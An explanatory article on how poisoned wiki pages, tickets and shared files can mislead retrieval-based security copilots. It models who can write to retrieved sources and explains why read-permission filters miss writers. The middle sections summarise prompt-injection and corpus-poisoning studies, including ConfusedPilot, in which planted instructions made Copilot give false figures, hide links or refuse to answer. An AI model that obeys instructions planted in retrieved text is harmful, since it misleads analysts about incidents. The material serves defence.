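# Who can write to the sources a security copilot searches

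## Security copilots, the sources they search, and what counts as writing to them

A security copilot is an assistant built on a language model that helps security staff investigate alerts and answer questions using the organisation's own data. Many of its users work in a security operations centre (SOC), the team that watches an organisation's computers and accounts for signs of attack. For each alert, an analyst has to find out what happened, whether it matters and what the organisation's procedures prescribe. This information is usually scattered across wikis, old tickets, shared drives and feeds of threat reports. The copilot searches these sources for the analyst and writes up what it finds.

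Many other people and programs can edit those sources. Anyone who can change the text that a copilot retrieves may be able to change what the analyst reads. A poisoned document is one that someone has written or altered to cause a wrong answer or a wrong step. Finding out who could write one first requires understanding how text gets from a wiki page into an answer.

### From the analyst's question to the answer

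Microsoft Security Copilot is a widely available example. Microsoft says every Microsoft 365 E5 subscription has included it since November 2025. The main uses Microsoft lists include investigating incidents, writing database queries, explaining suspicious scripts and drafting reports for managers. It relies on plugins for data, which connect it to other products such as Microsoft's Defender and Sentinel, or ServiceNow, where many organisations keep their tickets.

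Suppose that one user's account shows a run of failed sign-ins, and the analyst wants to know which investigation steps the organisation prescribes. Microsoft gives almost exactly this request as a sample prompt. Part of the work happens before anyone asks. Azure AI Search, Microsoft's service for searching an organisation's own documents, loads the response procedures into an index, a searchable copy of the sources. Next to the text the index holds vectors, lists of numbers that a separate model computes so that passages with similar meanings get similar numbers. The question then takes the following course, which Microsoft sets out in a slightly finer division:

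1. The analyst types the request and includes the words "Azure AI Search", without which the copilot does not call the search plugin.
2. The orchestrator, the part of the system that chooses among the available capabilities, draws up a plan.
3. The plugin searches the index by keyword and by vector, and returns the text that matches best, here perhaps a wiki page with the title "Repeated failed sign-ins".
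4. The system combines this text with the rest of the context, and the language model composes a reply from it.
5. The system formats the reply and runs safety checks on it.
6. The analyst receives the reply, the titles of the documents behind it and a process log that shows which capability the copilot used.

Microsoft says users can judge from the log whether a response came from a trusted source. But the log identifies a capability, and "search the index" covers every document in the index, whoever wrote it. The titles help a little more, but they have no links, so an analyst who wants to know who last edited a page has to find it in the wiki by hand. Microsoft also asks whoever sets up the connection for an API key and the fields that hold the vector, the text and the title, but has no setting for the author.

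### Two ways of connecting knowledge

Microsoft's *Describe knowledge base connections* lists material an organisation might want to connect: wikis, policy documents, investigation and response procedures, templates, historical data, libraries of saved queries, and public guidelines. An organisation can upload this material as files or connect it through an Azure AI Search index, and the choice greatly affects who can write to it.

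An uploaded file serves only the account that uploaded it, according to Microsoft's *Add a source by uploading a file (Preview)*. An analyst can add DOCX, MD, PDF or TXT files of up to 3 MB each and 20 MB in total. The copilot consults a file only if the analyst has switched it on and mentions "uploaded files" in the prompt. By default, all users, both Contributors and Owners, can upload files, but Owners can switch the feature off. An uploaded file does not update when its original changes. If the analyst took the procedure from the wiki, the file contains whatever the wiki's editors had written by that day.

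The person who connects Security Copilot to an index decides whether the connection applies to one user or to everyone in the workspace. Each time the indexing program runs, it can pick up new text from the sources. Security Copilot connects to only one index at a time, so an organisation that wants to search both its wiki and its old incidents has to load both into the same index or change the settings between questions. If both are in one index, a search can return a hasty note on a ticket instead of a carefully reviewed procedure.

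Both routes were still in preview in June 2026, meaning customers could use them before Microsoft had finished the feature, and the limits were the same as in January. Microsoft's change log, which has entries up to April 2026, lists many new agents but no change to either route.

Other makers name more of the systems that text can come from. Elastic, whose search software many security teams use for their logs, offers an AI Assistant with a Knowledge Base. Elastic's *AI Assistant Knowledge Base* lists GitHub, Jira, Teams, Google Drive, Slack and email among the platforms from which a connector can copy text into an index, and describes a web crawler that fetches pages from chosen sites on a schedule. Entries in the Knowledge Base are either private or global, and a user needs a separate privilege to change the global ones. That privilege controls who can attach a Slack channel's index for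 everyone to use, but not who can post in the channel, and the assistant can use new messages once they reach the index. A user can also mark an entry as required knowledge, which the assistant then receives as context with every message.

Elastic has since deprecated this assistant in favour of Agent Builder, which has no Knowledge Base and cannot read the old entries, according to Elastic's *Compare Agent Builder and AI Assistant*. Elastic says Agent Builder's tools query Elasticsearch indices as the current user, who needs a read privilege for them. Agent Builder can therefore presumably still use Slack messages in an answer if a connector has copied them into an index.

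A copilot can also query its sources live instead of searching an indexed copy. *MCP Integrations (Beta)*, from the security monitoring company Panther, describes how its assistant, Panther AI, queries Jira, Confluence, GitHub, Notion, PagerDuty and Slack live with the signed-in analyst's permissions. A poisoned page can then take effect as soon as someone saves it, without waiting for the next round of indexing. Panther AI treats whatever these tools return as untrusted input, which is a sensible default because so many people write in them. Datadog's *Bits Security Analyst* describes a more closed design, in which staff type background knowledge into the product's settings. Who can write to that part of the context depends largely on who can change the settings.

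### Access control lists and groups

Wikis and shared drives commonly check an access control list each time someone tries to open or change a document. The list is attached to the document and specifies what each user or group may do with it. For the page on failed sign-ins, the list might allow all staff to read the page and a group named SOC-Editors to read and edit it.

Sources grant the right to read a page separately from the right to edit it, since a company may want two thousand people to follow a procedure and only three to alter it. The right to read lets a person open the page and find it in a search, while the right to edit lets them change what everyone else will find there. Many systems have further rights in between, such as commenting on a page, attaching a file or creating new pages in a folder, and a higher right to change the access control list itself. Documents often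 take their list from the folder or wiki space they sit in, so one change at the top can alter the rights to hundreds of pages.

A group is a named set of accounts. Administrators prefer to give rights to groups because a new analyst then gets all the necessary rights by joining one and loses them on leaving. Microsoft assigns Security Copilot's Owner and Contributor roles through security groups in Entra ID, its directory of accounts. Groups make it harder to find out who can edit a page, because the access control list shows only the group's name. The members are listed in the directory, a different system with different administrators, and in many directories a group can contain other groups. Groups often have owners, who can add and remove members and need not be members themselves.

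### Readers, direct writers and effective writers

Three sets keep these matters apart. For any document d:

- R(d) is the set of its readers, the people and programs that the source allows to read d.
- W(d) is the set of its direct writers, the people and programs to whom the source grants the right to add or change text in d. Where the list names a group, its members belong to W(d).
- W*(d) is the set of its effective writers, which takes in everyone who can cause text to appear in d, directly or by controlling an account, group or program that can.

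R(d) is a poor guide to W(d). Two thousand people may be able to read d when only three can write to it directly, and some people can add text to a ticket queue that they have no right to browse. W(d) always lies inside W*(d). To find how much larger W*(d) is, we start with the direct writers and add everyone who can sign in to one of their accounts, steer one of the programs, or put a new member into a group that may edit. We then repeat the step for the people just added, and stop when a round adds nobody new.

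An invented example shows how W*(d) can be larger than W(d). The group SOC-Editors may edit the page on failed sign-ins, and its three members, Ana, Ben and Chloe, make up W(d). David set up the group when he ran the SOC. He now works in procurement, but nobody removed him as the group's owner. He cannot edit the page today, but within a few minutes he can add himself to the group, change a step in the procedure and remove himself. W*(d) therefore has at least four members. Erin at the help desk can reset David's password. If his account requires only a password, she can sign in as David and do the same, which makes her the fifth member. The page's access control list shows only the group's name, and the group's membership list shows only Ana, Ben and Chloe.

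Membership of W*(d) depends on ability. David belongs to it even if he has no wish to change the page and has forgotten that he owns the group. The set can also change over time. An intruder who steals Ana's password joins it at that moment.

A copilot retrieves from many documents, so the quantity of interest for the organisation is its write surface, the set of all effective writers to the documents that the copilot can retrieve. If D stands for those documents, then

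write surface = the union of W*(d) over all d in D.

Because this is a union, a person who can write to fifty pages counts once. D also has to include documents that do not exist yet. An employee who cannot edit any of the current pages in an indexed wiki space, but can create a new one there, is as much a part of the write surface as Ana.

### What counts as writing

For a copilot, writing is any act that ends with new or changed text in something it can retrieve. That is wider than what people usually mean by edit access:

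- Creating a page, ticket or file in a place that the index covers. The new document competes in the search with the older and perhaps better ones.
- Editing an existing document. The title can stay the same, and in Security Copilot the title is what the analyst sees.
- Commenting. Systems often allow comments from people who may not edit the page itself. A comment counts if the connector copies comments along with the page.
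- Attaching a file, if the indexing program extracts its text. Security Copilot reasons over text alone, so a screenshot matters only where some other program has first turned the picture into text.
- Submitting a form or sending a message to a support address. Such a route is an intake channel: people who cannot browse the source can still add text to it. The program that files the ticket is the direct writer, and the sender is an effective writer.
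- Syncing from another system. When a program copies text from one system into another, everyone who can write to the first can also write to the second, even if the access control list of the second mentions none of them.

Syncing is easy to underrate because it lets people add text without touching the index directly. Elastic's *Use AI Assistant's Knowledge Base to improve response quality* suggests adding a Slack channel about ongoing incidents and a GitHub repository of playbooks, the written procedures for handling particular threats. The GitHub connector can take in issues and pull requests as well as Markdown files. An issue is a report or question, and a pull request is a proposed change that a maintainer has yet to accept. A team may let only two maintainers change its playbooks and still have an index with text from anyone who opens an issue or pull request, including proposals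 the maintainers rejected.

The definition of writing excludes deletion because deletion cannot add a false procedure to the index, though it can do harm by removing a correct one.

Copilots can also be writers. Panther AI can create a Jira ticket when an analyst asks, if the analyst has enabled that tool. Datadog's assistant adds its conclusions as replies to the alerts an organisation sends to Slack or Jira. If another copilot searches the same tickets or channels, those conclusions become part of its sources. The copilot that posted them is then the direct writer, and anyone who can determine what it posts is an effective writer.

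## What a single person with edit access can do to the answers

Ana can edit the page on failed sign-ins, but she has no access to the language model, the index or the questions that other analysts type. The number of people who can edit a page matters mainly if changing one page can affect the copilot's answers. Researchers have tested this by adding false documents to a collection that a language model searches, then asking questions and checking the replies. They call a system that searches documents to answer questions retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG, and many of their papers have the abbreviation in the title.

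### An employee shares a false report

*ConfusedPilot* (RoyChowdhury, Luo and colleagues, 2024) reports an early test of a commercial product, Copilot for Microsoft 365, which answers office workers' questions from their company's documents. The attacker is an ordinary employee who can save a file to the company's SharePoint drive and share it with colleagues. She does not alter anyone's prompt, retrain the model, break into a server or gain extra privileges.

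Their scenario has three employees of an invented company. Alice, a regional manager, writes the genuine report on jacket sales, which are rising. Eve, a saleswoman in Alice's division, writes a second report in which sales are falling, and shares it with Alice and with Bob, the sales director. Bob then asks Copilot about jacket sales. His answer depended on what else Eve had put in her file:

- With false figures alone, Copilot gave both versions and linked to both files. The authors call this a failed attack, because Bob would notice the contradiction.
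- When the file also contained instructions addressed to Copilot, the answer gave only the false version, with a link to Eve's file.
- With further instructions, the link disappeared as well.
- Another variant made Copilot refuse the question altogether, although Alice's report was still on the drive.

Copilot's permission check did not help, because Eve had shared the file with Bob, which gave him the right to read it. Limiting Eve's own reading rights slowed the attack but did not stop it. When she could open only half of the 500 genuine documents on the subject, the answer took 587 seconds to change instead of 336.

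The false version always took some time to take over. It took 74 seconds with one false document and 100 genuine ones on the subject, and 406 seconds with 50 false and 500 genuine ones. After a false report was deleted, Copilot continued to use it for about 42 seconds, with a dead link. If Eve kept the file and removed only the false text, the old content persisted for about 74 seconds.

That is a short time, but the false figures can outlast the file. RoyChowdhury and colleagues describe how Bob might copy the answer into his own memo, which Copilot can then retrieve for others. The company would then have a second false document, written in good faith by a senior employee, and Eve could delete the first.

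The paper reports times but no success rates, so it is unclear how often Copilot followed the instructions. The printed answers are also slightly odd, because they put Alice's revenue figures next to Eve's falling percentages. Still, the experiment used a product companies were already buying, and the attacker needed only a permission that most office workers have.

### One false document among genuine ones

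Eve's false figures did not prevail in the answers until she added instructions. *Retrieved But Not Reliable* (Tran, Dang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of attacks and defences, distinguishes prompt injection, which plants instructions in the retrieved text, from corpus poisoning, which plants misleading evidence. The difference matters to a defender because a filter can look for text that gives orders to a program, but a false statement about a procedure looks much like a true one.

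Later experiments found that false statements can be enough. In *DenialRAG*, Zhurekbay, Liu and Li (2026) inserted one document of at most 100 words for each question. They took 100 questions from each of three public collections: Natural Questions and HotpotQA, which draw on Wikipedia, and MS MARCO, which draws on web pages. They used only questions that the system answered correctly before they inserted anything. In one example, the attacker wants the model to answer that the fourth season of the television series *Chicago Fire* has 24 episodes, when it has 23. The model received the five passages that best matched the question.

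Across eight models, the wrong answer appeared in 31 to 94% of replies. Mistral-7B, a small open model, gave it most often, in 86 to 94% of replies depending on the collection. GPT-5.5 gave it least often, in 44% of replies on two collections and 31% on MS MARCO.

Newer models are still vulnerable. Zhurekbay and colleagues also tested CorruptRAG-AK, an existing method that presents the wrong answer as more recent information, and it succeeded on GPT-5.5 in 69 to 91% of cases. Another existing method, which relies on direct instructions, succeeded on GPT-5.2 in 91 to 99% of cases. They suggest that a strong model can compare a plain falsehood with what it learned in training, but cannot easily tell whether a fact has changed since. This is worrying for security teams because their procedures do change.

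The scoring probably makes the rates somewhat too high, because any reply that contained the wrong answer counted as a success, even if it mentioned 24 episodes only to reject the number.

In *ToxicRAG*, Lu, Li and colleagues (2026) used the same three collections and again inserted one document per question. They tested four small models of roughly four to eight billion parameters and had another language model judge the replies. The attack succeeded for 86 to 91% of the questions from Natural Questions, 74 to 80% of those from HotpotQA and 61 to 63% of those from MS MARCO.

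The first of these figures needs considerable caution because the searchable collection for Natural Questions held only 115 to 127 genuine passages. The poisoned documents for all 100 questions were added at once, so they made up nearly half of the collection. MS MARCO had 9,139 genuine passages, so about one document in ninety was poisoned. That is closer to a company wiki, and the attack was least successful there.

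Each figure comes from a single run. The rate for Natural Questions was 88% in the main results but 71% in a later comparison with the same model, search program and stated settings. The experiment supports the claim that one document is often enough against small models, but it cannot settle whether the rate is nearer 70% or 90%.

One false passage can change an answer even when the model is also given many genuine ones. Zhurekbay and colleagues gave models up to 20 passages, only one of them poisoned. The attack still succeeded 93% of the time on Mistral-7B and 83% on Llama-3.1-8B, another small model. The researchers always included the poisoned passage, so the test does not show how often a search would find it.

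### Several poisoned passages at once

A person who can create one page can usually create several. *TriShieldRAG* (Mohanty, Patel and colleagues, 2026) measures how answers change as poisoned documents make up more of the retrieved passages. The paper mainly tests a three-layer defence. The first layer screens documents before they enter the index, the second ranks retrieved passages by how trustworthy they seem, and the third sends the question to three models from different companies and compares their answers.

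On the full Natural Questions collection of about 2.7 million passages, with five poisoned documents per question, the defence initially cut the attack's success rate from 79% to 1%. The researchers then changed only the formatting of the poisoned documents. All 500 passed the defence's first layer, and the attack succeeded in 62% of cases with the defence and 56% without it.

To see what the other two layers could do alone, the authors put together sets of five passages with a fixed number of poisoned ones. They asked 100 questions for each mixture:

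| Poisoned passages out of five | Replies with the attacker's answer | Average agreement among the three models |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 0.94 |
| 1 | 13% | 0.92 |
| 2 | 42% | 0.90 |
| 3 | 60% | 0.84 |
| 4 | 81% | 0.84 |
| 5 | 99% | 0.96 |

Once poisoned passages were in the majority, the attacker's answer won most of the time, but two poisoned passages out of five were enough to produce the wrong answer in 42% of cases. The researchers had expected the ranking layer to resist the attack until poisoned passages were in the majority. But that layer scores passages higher when they share wording with the others, and poisoned passages written to support the same claim often resemble each other. The scoring began to favour the poisoned passages when they made up about 21% of the total on Natural Questions, 25% on HotpotQA and 56% on MS MARCO.

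The last column shows why asking a second model may not catch errors. The three models' answers agreed most when all five passages were poisoned and almost every answer was wrong. The models were all given the same passages, so their agreement showed only that the passages were consistent with each other.

The 13% for a single poisoned passage is much lower than the rates Zhurekbay and colleagues found. The poisoned texts were different, and three models voted on each answer. Mohanty and colleagues acknowledge that the ranking layer also had an unrealistic advantage. It lowered the scores of the inserted documents because they carried a label marking them as poisoned, which Eve's file would not have.

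### From quiz questions to response procedures

None of these experiments used a security copilot or real security analysts. RoyChowdhury and colleagues tested a general office assistant, and the 2026 studies used public questions with short factual answers. Their percentages therefore don't predict how often a poisoned document would work in a SOC. Some differences make it less likely to work there, and others make it more likely.

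In laboratory tests the attacker knows the exact question, whereas a colleague has to guess it. Guessing is not very hard when the same kinds of alert come up every week, and the attack can still work when the wording differs. Zhurekbay and colleagues tested one defence in which a program rephrased each question before the search. Their attack's success on Mistral-7B fell from 89 to 78% on Natural Questions and from 86 to 70% on MS MARCO, but stayed about the same on HotpotQA.

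Another difference that favours the attacker is that a model has probably never seen a particular company's rules for locking an account, though it may have learned during training how many episodes a television season has. AstuteRAG, a defence that prompts the model to compare the retrieved passages with its own knowledge, reduced the success rate of Zhurekbay and colleagues' attack on GPT-5.2 to 8% on all three collections, but on Mistral-7B the rate remained between 75 and 86%. Even a strong model would have little knowledge of an internal procedure to compare with the passages.

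Genuine documents can protect an answer only if the copilot finds them. In a well-kept wiki, a new false page competes with the reviewed procedure and perhaps several old tickets, so it may not reach the top of the search results. In the MS MARCO test by Lu and colleagues, at least one poisoned document reached the top five for only 66% of questions. Another defence, RobustRAG, uses this competition by answering from small groups of passages separately and then taking a vote. It reduced the rate on Mistral-7B to between 17 and 37%. However, a vote needs several passages with the right answer, and many organisations keep a procedure on just one page.

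Edit access also lets Ana change a genuine document, whereas the attacker in Lu and colleagues' experiment can add a document but cannot change or delete a genuine one. If she alters a step on the only page about failed sign-ins, the copilot will find no correct version to compare with hers. The edited page will probably still rank about as high as before. Mohanty and colleagues cite a separate study, RAGShield, in which an insider changes a single number in a genuine document. The vectors of the old and new versions had a similarity above 0.999, where 1 means they point in the same direction.

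A procedure has steps, conditions and exceptions, and a model can misapply it even when every sentence describing it is true. Fan, Gao and colleagues (2026) studied this kind of error in *Right Facts, Wrong Rule*. One of their examples uses Android, where most software has the Apache 2.0 licence but patches to the kernel, the core of the operating system, have the GPLv2 licence. After they inserted two documents that correctly described the kernel rule and its limits, a model answered that GPLv2 covered most Android software.

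With two or three inserted documents per question, the models gave the attacker's answer 47.1% of the time on average, over 4,000 attempts on four question collections. When asked directly whether the rule applied, the same model correctly answered no in 76.2% of the cases it had gotten wrong. In a smaller comparison, explicitly checking whether each rule applied reduced the error rate from 70.8% to 16.4%.

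These are benchmark questions, but a copilot in a SOC could make the same kind of error. A page might correctly explain that analysts can close certain alerts from a test network without investigation, and the copilot might give the same advice for an alert from the payroll system. Checking the page for false statements would not reveal the problem, because the page contains none.

Analysts can also check the sources of an answer, but RoyChowdhury and colleagues largely assume how much this helps. They find it reasonable to suppose that two contradictory reports would make Bob, a fictional character, suspicious. An experienced analyst might well notice a missing step or an unfamiliar page title, though Security Copilot's unlinked titles make checking slower. If Ana has edited the official page, the citation is correct and the page matches the false answer. The analyst would then have to look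 at the page's edit history or remember what it used to say.

### The experiments start after the attacker has got in

The chance that a false document misleads a copilot on a given question has three parts:

P(wrong answer) = P(someone plants a false text) × P(the copilot retrieves it, once planted) × P(the model adopts it, once retrieved).

The success rates reported by Zhurekbay and colleagues and by Lu and colleagues combine the second and third parts. The table from Mohanty and colleagues covers only the third, because they chose the passages themselves. None of these studies measured the first part, which depends on how many people can write to the sources and whether any of them is hostile.

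Lu and colleagues assume that the attacker has write access and state that whether a real deployment would grant it is "outside the scope of the evaluation". The other researchers make similar assumptions with less emphasis. Zhurekbay and colleagues consider it realistic that an attacker could change one entry in an internal knowledge base. Mohanty and colleagues count anyone who can edit a shared wiki page as a possible attacker, and Fan and colleagues start with documents that are already searchable and open to the user. These assumptions are plausible, but none of the researchers counted how many people in an actual organisation could do any of this.

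The attacker's position in the organisation hardly matters in these experiments. Eve had no say in the company's sales strategy, and the attackers in the 2026 studies are given only the ability to insert a document. A false step on the page about failed sign-ins would have the same effect on the copilot whether Ana, David or Erin added it. An organisation that wants to know who could mislead its copilot therefore has to count all three.

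## Why inherited read permissions do not limit who can write

Many copilots check an analyst's permissions before they answer. With read-permission inheritance, the copilot retrieves only documents that the analyst may already read in the source. This protects confidential material, such as the fact that the company is investigating a junior analyst's manager. But the check doesn't consider who can edit a document, so the copilot can still retrieve text from people who should have no influence on the analyst's work.

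### How a permission gets from the source to the answer

Azure AI Search, the service behind Security Copilot's index connection, offers this check as a preview feature. Suppose the page on failed sign-ins is a file in Azure Data Lake Storage, where Microsoft's customers keep files in folders. Microsoft describes how the permission gets into the index, and Microsoft's *Query-time ACL and RBAC enforcement in Azure AI Search* describes what happens when someone asks a question:

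1. The indexer, the program that copies documents into the index, collects the access control lists of the storage container, of every folder on the way to the file, and of the file itself.
2. From these lists it computes the effective access, meaning who can actually open the file. A reader needs the execute right on each folder, which lets her pass through it, and the read right on the file.
3. The indexer saves the result next to the text, in fields usually named UserIds and GroupIds. A third field, RbacScope, identifies the container, for people who have access to all of it through a role.
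4. When the analyst asks a question, the application sends a token that identifies her. The search service takes her user ID from the token, looks up her groups in the directory and checks her roles on the container.
5. The service compares these with the fields of each document and returns only documents that match. One match is enough, so she gets the page if any of her groups is on the list, even if her own account is not.

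None of these fields records who may edit the page. The source's access control list does, because each entry pairs a user or group with rights such as read, write and execute. The indexer copies only the IDs of the users and groups that can read the page, not their other rights.

If all staff can read the page and SOC-Editors can also edit it, GroupIds contains both groups' IDs but doesn't show which group can edit. If an administrator then mistakenly gives all staff edit rights, the number of direct writers rises from three to two thousand. But GroupIds still contains the same two IDs, even after a fresh indexing run, and every analyst's search works as before.

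Azure's plain file storage, Blob Storage, grants access to a whole container through roles. People with the role Storage Blob Data Reader can open the files, and people with the role Storage Blob Data Contributor can also add, change and delete them. Microsoft says that people with either role can search the documents once the indexer has processed the container. The index stores a single string for the container, so a search gives the same results to people who can change the files as to people who can only read them.

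SharePoint sites commonly have groups named Owners, Members and Visitors. Members can usually edit, while Visitors can only read. According to Microsoft, the SharePoint indexer can store the IDs of these groups with the prefix "spg:". The index does not distinguish groups that can edit from groups that can only read, though an administrator could find out by looking up each ID in SharePoint. Microsoft also recommends hiding the permission fields from search results, so a copilot normally could not show an analyst even the list of readers.

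When the indexer cannot collect a source's permissions, the organisation has to write its own program to load that source into the index. The program supplies both the text and the list of people who may read it, so anyone who controls the program can invent a document and choose which analysts can read it.

### Connectors that record only "grant" or "deny"

Microsoft Graph connectors, also called Copilot connectors, bring content from systems such as ServiceNow and Confluence into Microsoft 365. Each imported item has its own access control list. Microsoft's *Use external groups to manage permissions to Copilot connectors data sources* shows the list for a sample ticket about a payment gateway error. Its three entries grant access to an escalations group and a single user, and deny access to a different group.

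An entry in this list gives an account's type, ID and directory, and either "grant" or "deny". Someone who may only read the ticket has the same entry as someone who may rewrite it. Microsoft's *Understand access controls and data security*, a training unit for developers, lists essentially the same parts. Every item needs at least one entry, and that entry can grant access to everyone in the organisation.

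Many of the source's groups do not exist in Microsoft's directory. For these, the connector needs an external group, a copy of the Confluence or ServiceNow group that someone has to keep up to date. External groups can contain other groups, but Microsoft describes them as a way to manage permission to view. Even a fully up-to-date copy of SOC-Editors would appear in the item's access list only as a group of readers.

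Rovo, the search tool and assistant from Atlassian, which makes Jira and Confluence, has a similar design. Atlassian's *How Teamwork Graph connector permissions are kept in sync* describes what happens when someone adds, restricts or deletes a document in Google Drive, Confluence or SharePoint, and every case concerns who can find the document afterwards. If an employee adds a document without restrictions, anyone on the company's Rovo site can get it through the assistant. The employee doesn't need the consent of the colleagues whose answers may now include it.

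### The people who can reach one analyst

The filter retrieves document d for analyst u only if u is in R(d), the set of d's readers. The test does not use W*(d), the set of people who can cause text to appear in d. For each analyst there is therefore a set S(u) of people who can put text in front of him or her through the copilot:

S(u) = the union of W*(d) over all indexed documents d with u in R(d).

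The condition "u in R(d)" determines which documents count, but every effective writer of those documents counts, however many there are.

When an analyst gains the right to read another document, the formula adds that document to the union, which may add people to S(u) but can never remove any. An analyst who can read everything a colleague can is therefore exposed to at least as many writers as that colleague.

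Senior analysts can usually read more than junior ones, so they are usually the most exposed. They may also be the ones who decide whether to shut down a server or suspend a colleague's account. But a junior analyst who reads an open ticket queue may be exposed to more people than a senior one who reads only a few restricted folders. S(u) counts people and does not measure the chance of a wrong answer, and an analyst who can read more will often have more genuine documents to compete with a false one.

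The union of the sets S(u) for all the copilot's users is the whole write surface, because the copilot can retrieve a document only if at least one user may read it. The filter excludes only writers whose documents no user may read. Every other writer is in at least one user's set, and the sets overlap a great deal.

### Two analysts and two documents

An invented case shows how this works. The index contains two documents:

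- The page on failed sign-ins, p, which all staff may read. Its effective writers are still Ana, Ben, Chloe, David and Erin.
- The notes on a suspected insider, q, which only Ana, Grace, Hugo and Ines may read. All four may also edit them. To keep the sums simple, suppose that nobody else can take over their accounts or change the list.

Farid is a junior analyst who can read only p. Grace is a senior analyst who can read both.

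| Analyst | Documents the copilot can use | People in S(u) | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Farid, with the filter | p | Ana, Ben, Chloe, David, Erin | 5 |
| Grace, with the filter | p and q | Ana, Ben, Chloe, David, Erin, Grace, Hugo, Ines | 8 |
| Either, without a filter | p and q | Ana, Ben, Chloe, David, Erin, Grace, Hugo, Ines | 8 |

Grace's total is eight, not nine, because Ana can write to both documents and is counted only once. The filter protects Farid from text by three people, but it doesn't protect Grace from anyone's text because she can read everything in the index.

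If Farid joins the insider investigation and gets the right to read q, the number of people who can write to the sources the copilot searches for him also rises to eight. Nobody has gained edit rights, but Hugo can now change the copilot's answers to Farid.

### Secrecy and integrity

Computer scientists have long distinguished between controlling who can read information, which they call secrecy or confidentiality, and controlling who can write it, which they call integrity. The MITRE Corporation, a research organisation working for the US Air Force, produced the early formal work on both.

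*Secure Computer Systems* (Bell and LaPadula, 1973) defines a compromise as unauthorised access to information. In its model, a program acting for a user may access a document only if the program's clearance is at least as high as the document's classification and the program has every need-to-know category attached to the document. Bell and LaPadula prove that a system which starts in a secure state stays secure if each new access meets this condition and nobody changes the clearances, classifications or categories. The filter in Azure AI Search has no clearance levels, but it applies the same principle by comparing what is on record about the person asking with what is on record about the document.

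The proof does not depend on whether access means reading, writing or something else, so a system could be secure by this definition even if all its users could rewrite every document they could open. Bell and LaPadula mention "preservation of integrity of the information" only among extra criteria for a system's reliability, along with preventing deadlock.

Bell (1974), in a later volume of *Secure Computer Systems*, treats reading, writing and appending as separate kinds of access. The refined model has a rule to stop programs from moving secrets into less secret files, but the rule can still allow a program to append text to a highly classified file it may not read. This doesn't threaten secrecy, because no secret leaves the file, but someone who has never seen the rest of the file could add false information to it. Similarly, a customer who emails a support address can add text to a ticket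 queue without being able to read the queue.

*Integrity Considerations for Secure Computer Systems* (Biba, 1977) gives the example of a database of interstate transport routes. Most programs that use it do nothing critical, but in a national emergency the military would depend on it to move supplies. The database should be "observable by everyone" and "modifiable by no one", and a single security level cannot express both requirements. The same problem arises with a response procedure that two thousand people follow and three people maintain.

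Biba's solution is to give every program and document a separate integrity level, which reflects how much damage a malicious change could do. If il stands for this level, the strict version of the policy has two rules for documents:

- A program s may read document d only if il(d) ≥ il(s).
- A program s may change document d only if il(s) ≥ il(d).

Together, the rules guarantee that information cannot pass from a lower integrity level to a higher one, even through a chain of programs and files. The rule for reading reverses the secrecy rule, under which someone with a high clearance may read less secret documents. It bars a program with a high integrity level from reading less trustworthy documents. A copilot that advises on whether to isolate a payroll server would presumably need a high level, so it could not use a wiki page that any employee can edit.

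Biba also describes a looser policy that controls who may change a document but lets programs read documents of any level. Each program must then check whether it can rely on what it reads. A copilot with inherited read permissions is in roughly this position, but the experiments with poisoned documents suggest that language models are poor at such checks.

Another of Biba's policies, named after the low-water mark, lowers a program's integrity level to that of the least trustworthy document it has read:

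new il(s) = the lower of il(s) and il(d).

If a copilot writes an answer from four passages of a reviewed procedure and one comment from an open ticket queue, the answer would have the integrity level of the ticket queue under this policy. Biba considers the policy awkward because a program can lose the right to change files it needs and can recover only by starting again. This would be less of a problem for a copilot that starts afresh with every question. Assigning the levels would be harder, because the permission fields in Azure AI Search don't show who can write to a source.

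An organisation could add its own field recording who can write to each document. Azure AI Search combines its permission filter with any other filter in the query, so a custom application could search only documents with a small, known group of writers. Security Copilot's connection form has no setting for such a filter, so the organisation would need to put those documents in a separate index, and analysts could not search old tickets along with it. Biba describes the same drawback of the strict policy, which puts many documents out of a program's reach.

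Biba, too, discusses access control lists, and warns about relying on them. On Multics, the shared computer system for which Biba was writing, anyone who could modify a directory could give himself access to the files below it. Bell describes the same kind of control in the 1974 volume. Biba suggests a tool that would list all users who might gain access to a given file. This tool would have helped find W*(d) by identifying people like David, who can change who has access, but not necessarily people like Erin, who can take over someone else's account.

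### What the filter does achieve

The filter does have some effect on writers, since it reduced Farid's number from eight to five. As long as Hugo writes only in the restricted notes, his text cannot appear in Farid's answers.

Hugo may be able to get around this by writing somewhere else. If the sources and the index allow it, he can create a page that all staff can read, or share a document with Farid, as Eve did with her false sales report. This adds him to S(Farid), which grows to six people. In Rovo, removing the restrictions from an existing document has the same effect for everyone on the site. Farid does not have to accept or open the document first.

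Hugo can also share the false page only with Farid. If Grace asks her copilot the same question, the filter leaves the page out and she gets the correct procedure. This helps Hugo, because the filter hides the page from the colleagues most likely to notice that it is wrong.

R(d) also gives some indication of how many people can write to a document. In wikis and shared drives, people who may edit a document can normally read it too, so W(d) is a subset of R(d), and a document with four readers has at most four direct writers. This limit is useful for the notes on the insider, but it is far too high to be useful for a page that all staff may read.

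The limit applies only to direct writers. If the page were closed to everyone outside the SOC, David would still own the group SOC-Editors, so he would be in W*(d) but not in R(d). Where outsiders can add text through an intake channel, even W(d) may not be a subset of R(d), because the program that files their messages may not have permission to read the queue.

A better argument for relying on read permissions, which Biba makes in a footnote, is that someone who can be trusted with a secret is unlikely to sabotage it. This is quite plausible in the armed forces, where people must pass a background check to get a clearance. The argument also has some force for the notes on the insider, since the company presumably chose their four readers with care. It has much less force for an ordinary wiki, which all staff can read because the company sees no harm in letting them. A copilot that draws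 on both may give Grace answers containing text from either.

### When the read check is missing or wrong

These limits apply even when the filter works as intended. In practice it may be missing, out of date or based on incomplete lists.

Security Copilot's connection to Azure AI Search, for example, uses an API key, a secret string that identifies the connection and not the analyst. The form that Microsoft describes has no setting for individual analysts' permissions. If the index has no permission fields either, everyone who uses the connection can retrieve everything in the index, so Farid is exposed to the same eight people as Grace.

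If the index has permission fields, which documents a search returns depends on whether Security Copilot sends the analyst's user token along with the key. Microsoft's set-up instructions do not mention a user token. According to Microsoft, some earlier preview versions of the search service returned all documents when an application sent a valid key without a user token. Since November 2025, such a query has returned only documents open to everyone.

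An organisation can test the permission filter with a harmless document that only one analyst may read. If a colleague's copilot can quote it, the filter is not working. If the permitted analyst's copilot cannot find it, the connection is probably not sending a token, and the copilot is answering from public documents alone. Public documents have the most readers, so R(d) is least useful for them as a limit on the number of writers.

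Administrators can also turn the filter off for a single query by adding a special header, which helps them find out why a document is missing from someone's results. This requires a role that allows such queries. One such role, Search Index Data Contributor, also lets its holders import data, so they can write to the index without changing any of the sources.

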